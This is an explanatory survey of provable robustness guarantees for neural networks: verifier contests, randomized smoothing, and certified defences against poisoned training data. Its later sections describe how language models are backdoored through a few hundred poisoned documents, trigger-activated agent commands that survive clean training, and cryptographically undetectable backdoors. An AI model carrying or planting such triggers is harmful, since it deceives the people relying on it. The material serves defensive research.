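Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have $2^{300}$ of them, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth of the search to these cases, since the rest of a network consists of linear formulas, which standard software handles easily.

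*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a fast verification method that worked for every network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, each of which encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was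 fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' solver postponed splitting a neuron into cases until necessary, and could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods. In the 2026 contest, four tools solved all 100 of Manino's networks.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

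VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the main track contained 3,373 questions, each specifying a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 questions (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases (59 per cent of all questions) and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

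The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets of questions.

| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
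| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

On traffic signs, the winner settled 80 per cent of the questions, every one by finding a counterexample, so a high share of settled questions does not mean that the networks are safe. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of the questions about it allowed changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters and were much harder, even with a limit of 1/255.

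These percentages also depend on the choice of questions. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the proposers left out images that a basic method could verify, so the table understates the share of ordinary images for which a proof is possible. But a provider without specialists might do worse than the winner. SuperSimple, an entry that combines a standard attack with basic linear bounds, settled 46 per cent of the main track.

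### How much accuracy can be proved

The certified accuracy figures come from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen supplied to the contest. Kaulen used certified training, which rewards a network for having tight bounds as well as correct answers, and tried to verify all 10,000 test images for each network. Ladner and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, the best network had 66.0 per cent certified accuracy and 83.5 per cent clean accuracy. At 8/255, the best figures were 35.5 per cent certified and 57.2 per cent clean.

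Both figures for 8/255 are far below those of the top adversarially trained model on RobustBench. A provider must therefore choose between a network that provably resists every permitted attack on about a third of images and one that has so far resisted the known attacks on about three quarters. The second is also far more accurate on unaltered images. It is probably the better choice for most products, unless a wrong answer is so harmful that the provider would accept lower accuracy to get proven robustness on some images.

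Attempts at a proof can also time out. Kaulen allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ended without a result. At 2/255, a wider version of the best network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3 per cent, but 14.3 per cent of its images timed out, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. The narrower network's lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

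*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the search for cases by building networks with a known limit on their sensitivity. If a score can change by at most $K$ times the $\ell_2$ distance the input moves, a score of $s$ cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least $s/K$. In the toy detector, each of the two layers can stretch a change by at most $\sqrt2$, so $K$ is 2 and the certified distance is $0.3/2=0.15$. This happens to equal the true distance at which the score reaches zero. In a deep network, multiplying the limits of all the layers usually overestimates the sensitivity so much that the certified distance becomes tiny.

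Hu and colleagues keep the limit tight by using layers that preserve distances, as a rotation does. They trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters this way and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier models of this type. A provider has to build the network in this form from the start, so the method cannot be used on a ready-made model from a supplier.

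### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the version that most researchers now use. To classify an image, the method makes many copies and adds random noise to each, drawing the noise for every colour value from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

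If the top class has a probability of at least $p$ on a noisy copy, and $p$ is more than one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share $p$ of the distribution below it.

The formula holds for any classifier because the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap. If one class wins 99 per cent of the votes around the original, it cannot do very badly around an image a short distance away, since many of the same noisy copies could have come from either. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the worst case. When an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the class keeps a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a move of 0.5 leaves it with at least 91 per cent. It could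 lose its majority only at

$$R=0.5\times2.326\approx1.16.$$

A distance of 1.16 allows only a small change to a colour image, even though colour values run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each by only $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.003$, about three quarters of one of the 255 steps in brightness. An attacker who concentrates the change on a single pixel still cannot turn it from black to white, because that changes three values by 1 each and has a norm of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. A sticker on a road sign changes the image far more than this, so the certificate does not cover it.

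The noise is very large by comparison. With $\sigma=0.5$, it moves a typical value by about 128 brightness steps, so an ordinary classifier would recognise very little. Researchers therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), using ready-made diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, as denoisers has produced state-of-the-art results.

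### The bound on p is an estimate

Nobody can calculate the true probability of the top class, so the computer estimates it by counting votes. *RRISE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which replaces the observed share of votes with a lower confidence bound. This limits the radius even when every copy votes for the same class. At 99.9 per cent confidence, a unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a bound on $p$ of 0.933 and, for $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 0.75. The radius rises only to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and to about 1.9 with 100,000.

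At this confidence level, the bound on $p$ may be too high for up to one image in a thousand on average. A provider that certifies 10,000 scans should expect up to ten certificates to rely on a bound that is too high, although there might be no successful attack on any of those scans. This risk is small compared with others in a real system, but the provider should state the confidence level along with the radius.

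The larger problem is computing time. *RRISE* reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Researchers therefore often certify only a small sample. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images, so a certified accuracy of about 50 per cent would have a sampling error of roughly six percentage points either way.

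Some recent methods save time by predicting the result of the vote instead of running it. *RRISE* trains a second network to make this prediction, then calibrates the radii on a set of test images. Its guarantee covers the share of radii that are correct across similar images, which is weaker than a bound calculated separately for each scan. It also holds only if future scans resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker may be able to violate this condition by choosing which scans to submit.

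*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports some of the highest recent figures, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of all the changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, the new method's certified accuracy was 86.1 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0 per cent at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for an earlier method. But the new method calculates the effect of the noise with a simplified, locally linear version of the model. Unless a provider can bound the error in that simplification, these results are closer to estimates than to proofs, and comparing them directly with certificates from an actual vote would be misleading.

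### Why large images are harder

Smoothing gives its best results for the $\ell_2$ norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for other norms. For a broad class of noise distributions and any norm $\ell_p$ with $p$ above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}$$

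as the number of values $d$ grows. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this becomes $1/\sqrt d$. Kumar and colleagues also showed that ordinary Gaussian noise is already about as good as possible in this respect, so there is little hope of escaping the limit with a cleverer choice from the same class.

A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same vote certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius one seventh the size. To certify the usual benchmark limit of 8/255 on the larger image with $p=0.99$, the provider would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, more than five times the whole brightness range. The model could reduce that noise by averaging each 7-by-7 block of pixels, but this would shrink the image to 32 by 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and a small tumour might no longer be visible.

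### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for one norm gives limited protection under another. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.16 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to 0.003 on the large image. A certificate for $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 8/255 covers $\ell_2$ changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker under an $\ell_2$ limit can put the entire change into one value. A provider that needs protection from both kinds of attack has to certify against both.

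Researchers can also define more realistic sets of input changes, but so far these tend to be small or hard to interpret. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers slight movements of a robot's camera. The winner proved that the classification stays the same in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. For text, the contest's sentence classifier first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the permitted set is a box around the numbers for several paraphrases. A counterexample in that box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside it. A proof about such a box would be weak evidence that a CV screener gives the same result when a CV is reworded.

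Many inputs have no certificate. Kaulen's best network at 8/255 classifies 57.2 per cent of images correctly but has certificates for only 35.5 per cent. The verifier found an actual attack for about 20 per cent of the images, so timeouts account for little of the gap. The provider has to decide what the product should do when an input has no certificate. A detector could send every such scan to a radiologist, but an attacker could then create extra work by making scans impossible to certify.

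A certified output can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only certified outputs that match a known correct label. A hospital does not have these labels for new patients.

The verifier may make mistakes. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the software in a product rounds its results. Earlier VNN-COMP contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so the judges might count both tools as correct when one proved a property and another refuted it. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples against the exact limits, using a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network. Providers can reduce this risk by requiring the score to stay some distance above zero and by testing on the software they will ship.

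Programming errors are more serious. The contest's judges found one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winner reported only 123. The proposers had removed images with known attacks from that set, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT also received ten penalties on other questions, though it may have made a real advance on this set.

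The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, even though its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A tool's origins are evidently a poor guide to its reliability. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would give an assessor much better evidence than an unchecked result.

Finally, a certificate covers only the analysed calculation. If the detector's software shrinks and compresses each scan before classification, a proof about the network's input does not apply to the original file unless the analysis includes those steps. With smoothing, the certificate applies to the vote, so it no longer holds if a provider runs the classifier only once to save time. These certificates also do not cover poisoned training data, which requires a different kind.

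### The dispute over certified robustness

Cullen and colleagues argue in the title of their paper that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". They worry that certificates create false confidence, and warn that they may also help attackers. Someone who can see the certified radius for an input knows where not to search, so can find an adversarial example with less effort. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They also complain that researchers rarely compare the resources different methods require, and that a radius of 2, say, means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are.

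*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is worthwhile because resistance to small input changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and because certification ends the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. The second argument is hard to dismiss after Tramèr and colleagues' results, since no future attack can lower a correctly calculated certified accuracy.

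The two sides disagree more about attackers than about the mathematics. Suppose a detector receives a scan and proves that its answer is the same for every scan within a distance $\varepsilon$. If an attacker had altered the scan by less than $\varepsilon$, the original would also lie within that distance and receive the same answer, so the attack would not have changed the result. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for attackers who stay within the limit, but they object that the detector cannot determine whether an attacker did, and that real attackers have no reason to.

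A certificate is most useful when something outside the model enforces the limit on input changes. A sensor whose readings can be wrong by at most 1 per cent has a natural perturbation set, and so does a form that accepts only certain values. Nothing similar limits what a stranger can do to an uploaded photograph. The argument for treating certificates as a minimum requirement is stronger for photographs, because a model that fails after invisible changes is unlikely to withstand visible ones. But state-of-the-art networks fail that minimum on most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, so a regulator that required certificates for image classifiers would mainly be requiring less accurate products. Cullen and colleagues' worry about false confidence seems a reason to describe certificates precisely rather than to stop producing them.

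### Where proofs fit

The best-known success involves ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions, which Katz and colleagues used as their test case in 2017. Its prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice about turning.

For two aircraft, engineers can state a rule for a range of distances, angles and speeds, such as which advice the network must never give when the other aircraft is close and straight ahead. A proof of that rule covers every situation in the range, including ones that no test flight has encountered. In image classification, nobody can write down exactly which sets of pixels show a tumour, so researchers instead verify small regions around individual images.

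Some of the original ACAS Xu questions took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. The tools found counterexamples to 47. These are also useful, because each shows engineers a specific situation in which the network breaks a rule.

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied the contest with networks that estimate how much longer a part will last. One rule, monotonicity, requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change. Other questions allow errors of 5 to 40 per cent, far more than anyone can certify for a photograph, but in only 2 to 16 readings at a time. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

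Credit scoring has some of the same advantages. If the model is a small neural network and applicants can change too many fields for a lender to test every combination, a verifier can bound the score over a whole range of account balances at once and treat each loan purpose as a separate case. The lender could then try to prove that borrowing up to €5,000 to raise an account balance would not move a particular applicant from rejection to approval. It would first have to decide which fields an applicant can really change, because the proof would cover only changes to those fields.

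Even in aviation, proofs about a network's advice do not show that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on the sensors, how quickly the pilot reacts and how the aircraft move. CORA, another of the contest's tools, can analyse a network together with the machine it controls, for instance to check whether a car keeps a safe distance over a set period. Engineers then need an accurate model of the car as well as of the network.

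## What can be guaranteed against poisoned training data

The certificates for inputs apply to a model that has already been trained, so they can't rule out tampering with its training data. A guarantee against poisoning has to bound how many training samples an attacker could add, remove or alter without changing the model's output.

### What ordinary tests reveal

Some attackers want to lower a model's general performance, as a competitor might by filling a shared data set with wrong labels. A provider can measure this damage on test data it trusts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models that differed only in the share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted training text. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

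$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

If the training objective varied smoothly with $\varepsilon$, the exponent $a$ would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain them with a theory in which $a$ is below 2, so reducing the poison reduces the damage more slowly than it would if $a$ were 2. They could detect small losses because they had a matching model trained on clean data for each poisoned one. A provider usually has no such model and might blame a one-point loss on difficult data.

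Other attackers want a wrong answer for one chosen input. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a detector to miss one patient's tumour, and the provider tests it on 10,000 scans. The attack lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and only if that patient's scan is in the test set. Test accuracy also doesn't reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test inputs lack the trigger.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

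*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certificate that covers any kind of tampering with a limited number of training samples. The provider splits the training data into $k$ parts and trains a separate model on each. Every new input goes to all $k$ models, and the system returns the most common answer.

A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each sample to a part, using only the sample's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after division by $k$. With 250 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 1,003 goes into part 3. An inserted or removed sample therefore affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If the provider assigned samples to parts in rotation, one inserted sample would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and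 Feizi sorted the samples in each part and fixed the random seed.

Suppose a lender has 250 such models. For one application, 160 vote to approve, 70 to reject and 20 to refer it to a member of staff. At worst, each inserted or removed sample moves one vote from "approve" to "reject", which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 45 such changes the vote is tied at 115 each. If ties favour "approve", the decision withstands 45 changes, and otherwise it withstands 44. In general, the number is

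$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, $t$ is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 if they don't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes one version and inserts another, possibly in a different part. A certificate for 45 changes therefore covers only 22 altered records.

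The lender can use this result even if its data set is already poisoned. If no more than 45 records are poisoned, removing them wouldn't change the decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (a 2023 paper on these voting methods) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors. If an application contains a trigger, its certificate means that models trained without the poison would have given the same answer. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the application that would fool even models trained on clean data.

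### The cost in accuracy and computation

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. "Changes withstood" is how many training images can be inserted or removed while half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer. The training time is the total for all the models on one graphics processor.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Training time |
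|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5.0 hours |

No certificate can exceed $k/2$, so a provider needs many models to withstand many changes. But each extra model leaves less data for the others. With 3,000 models, each trains on about 20 digits, which is enough for a useful vote because digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10, 250 models train on about 200 photographs each, and most of their answers are wrong. The best result there withstands nine changes in 50,000 images, less than 0.02 per cent of the training data, and the vote is about 25 percentage points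 less accurate than the ordinary model on RobustBench. Prediction also takes more computation, since every input has to go through every model.

The method works much better if the attacker can change only the labels. A hospital might use this version if its scans come straight from its own scanner but outside contractors label them. All the models can then learn visual features from the full set of scans, and the hospital splits only the labels among them. On CIFAR-10, the vote of 1,000 models trained this way was 89 per cent accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood changes to 392 training labels. The hospital would need good evidence that nobody could tamper with the scans.

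### The lethal dose conjecture

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens these certificates by using each sample in several models, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many votes it can affect. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, trained the models on altered copies of their images as well as the originals, which helped each model learn more from its small part of the data. Choosing better alterations doubled the number of changes to the training data that the certificate covers on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

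The same paper conjectures a limit for every possible defence. If the best learning method needs $n$ clean samples to classify a particular input correctly, then a defence with $N$ training samples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. A set of 50,000 scans could therefore tolerate about 50 poisoned scans for a type of tumour that takes 1,000 scans to learn, and about 10 for a rarer type that takes 5,000. These figures are orders of magnitude, because the conjecture does not specify a constant factor.

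The reasoning is that if 50 of 50,000 scans are poisoned, a random 1,000 contain one on average, so the learner can't count on getting a clean set of the size it needs. Partition voting comes close to the limit. Splitting the 50,000 scans into 50 parts gives each model the 1,000 it needs, and a unanimous vote of 50 withstands 25 changes. If the conjecture is true, a better voting method can improve on this by no more than a constant factor, and larger gains require models that learn from less data.

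Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simplified problems, such as memorising unrelated items, but not in general. The conjecture assumes an attacker who can both insert and remove samples, though many outsiders cannot remove them. It also considers each test input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may therefore exaggerate the threat to general performance, where a single set of poisoned samples has to harm many inputs.

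### Generated text and models from outside suppliers

Voting is harder to apply to a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each choice on the tokens before it. If poisoned data changes the first token, certificates for the later ones no longer apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies whole sequences and distinguishes two properties. Stability means no token changes. Validity means the model doesn't produce a specified harmful output, such as the wrong account number in a payment instruction. Validity is often more useful, because even a harmless rewording breaks stability.

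Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's calls to other software would remain valid even if up to 0.5 per cent of the training data were changed. In separate attack tests, training models on different parts of the data and having them vote reduced the success rate of backdoors from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Generating each answer is still too slow, because many models have to run for every token.

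These certificates cover only the data that the provider splits. The provider of a CV screener usually starts from a language model pre-trained by another company, and receives the model's parameters but not its training data. The provider could fine-tune 250 copies on separate parts of its own data and let them vote, but a backdoor in the original model could remain in every copy and cause them all to give the same wrong output.

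### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to describe the threat to pre-trained models as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker would have to poison far more text to compromise a larger model. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

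The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one did not protect it.

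Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the figure of 250 documents is specific to one simple behaviour, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more. They also did not test whether the backdoor in their pre-trained models would survive the later training that turns them into safe assistants.

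The result also shows why a supplier could hardly use partition voting for pre-training. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the supplier would need at least 500 models that all agree. If the largest model's 260 billion tokens were split among them, each would get 520 million. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

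Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned to make the models issue a command chosen by the attacker when they saw a trigger. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since after pre-training the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model 58.3.

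With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents may be too few for a complicated backdoor that also has to survive further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that made models favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. How much of the effect survives evidently depends on the behaviour and the training, so a provider can't infer it from model size.

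### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest firm that trains the model can do more than an outsider who tampers with the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of customers and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

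The paper proves that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two settings. In one, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. The construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank would need an infeasible amount of time to find even one application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one.

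In the other setting, the bank can inspect the parameters and the training data. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even so, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. This proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer, not the deep networks in most current products.

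Both results assume that the trainer is malicious and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data alone would leave detectable traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related limit for attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. But if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models, attackers installed a learnable secret rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was too hard to learn, neither did better than guessing.

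The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a provider normally has none before an incident. An existing search tool could generate usable examples from the model itself when the trigger combined a few pieces of text, but it mostly failed when the trigger combined ten. Kaneko's theorem is therefore most useful after an attack has been discovered, when the provider wants to find the whole rule instead of blocking one input at a time.

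Undetectable backdoors also limit the certificates for inputs. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, and a dishonest trainer can make an indistinguishable backdoored version in which every input has an adversarial example. A fast and correct verifier that could certify the honest model would tell the two apart, because it could never certify the backdoored one. So no such verifier can exist, even though the honest model is robust. Any certificate that a correct verifier issues remains valid.

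### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client might remove a backdoor it can't detect, comparing this to washing one's hands without checking for germs. The method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a 100-hour clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for $20+57$, which is 77, and $30-57$, which is 73 on this clock. The user then asks for $77+73$, which gives 50. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, since $0.85^3\approx0.61$. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs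 the program gets wrong.

To avoid triggering a backdoor in a machine-learning model, the client replaces a suspicious input with several random ones that each look normal. For example, if credit risk depends almost linearly on the details in an application, the client can calculate one applicant's score from the model's scores for other, random applications. The backdoor affects only rare inputs, so it is unlikely to affect most of these. This works without access to the model's parameters, and even if the model is malicious, as long as it is accurate on average, which ordinary testing can establish.

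The proofs require the true answers to follow a nearly linear or polynomial rule, or to belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. Some credit data may come close to this, but nobody has shown that the presence of a tumour in an X-ray does. Even when the conditions hold, the proofs guarantee only that the result is essentially what a model trained on clean data would have given, which can still be wrong.

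Adding random noise to inputs, as in randomised smoothing, is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for every input near the target, so that the noisy copies all produce the wrong answer.

### What records, filters and retraining can support

Provenance records show where each training sample came from and who could change it. They can therefore help establish how many samples an attacker could have changed, which is needed to apply a voting certificate. In the lender's example, the approval withstands 45 changes. If reliable provenance records show that outsiders contributed only 40 training samples, those samples cannot have decided the outcome, whatever they contain. If outsiders could instead edit 40 of the lender's own samples, each edit would count as two changes, and the certificate would not cover the total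 of 80.

Without a vote, provenance supports narrower claims. It can show who had access to the data and which records to remove after an incident. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the fingerprint, but not that the file was clean then. The provider of a CV screener can use one to prove that it installed exactly the model its supplier published, without knowing what data the supplier trained it on. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, recommends provenance and integrity checks but calls preventing poisoning in large training pipelines an open problem.

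Filters can reduce the amount of poison, but they have to catch nearly all of it. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90 per cent, 250 remain, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Graf and colleagues simulated outsiders adding text to web pages. Standard filters let through 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted text and 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary text in the same places. Since the two rates are similar, the filters were probably rejecting low-quality pages rather than detecting the poison.

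A provider also can't check each data set separately and assume that the combination is safe. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, and to none without it. They suggest that the clean examples teach the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead of the task. A lender could therefore buy one data set that seems harmless in a trial and another that is clean, and still end up with a backdoor when it trains a model on both.

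Auditing the finished model helps somewhat. With the task to examine specified in advance, the method in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, and flagged one of 30 clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned, the audit would find about six of them and wrongly flag about 33 clean ones. The method did better on strong backdoors, detecting at least 45 of the 53 that worked 60 per cent of the time or more. A clean audit result is useful evidence, but a poor basis for claiming that the model has no backdoor.

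The evidence on further training with clean data is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened their backdoor, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three further stages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can persist through this kind of training. A provider can test whether a backdoor still works after retraining only if it knows the trigger; otherwise, it can report only that it retrained the model.

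Retraining from scratch supports a stronger claim, because the new model does not depend on the data the provider removed. The claim is only as reliable as the provenance records used to identify that data, and a provider that builds on someone else's model cannot make it about the pre-training data.

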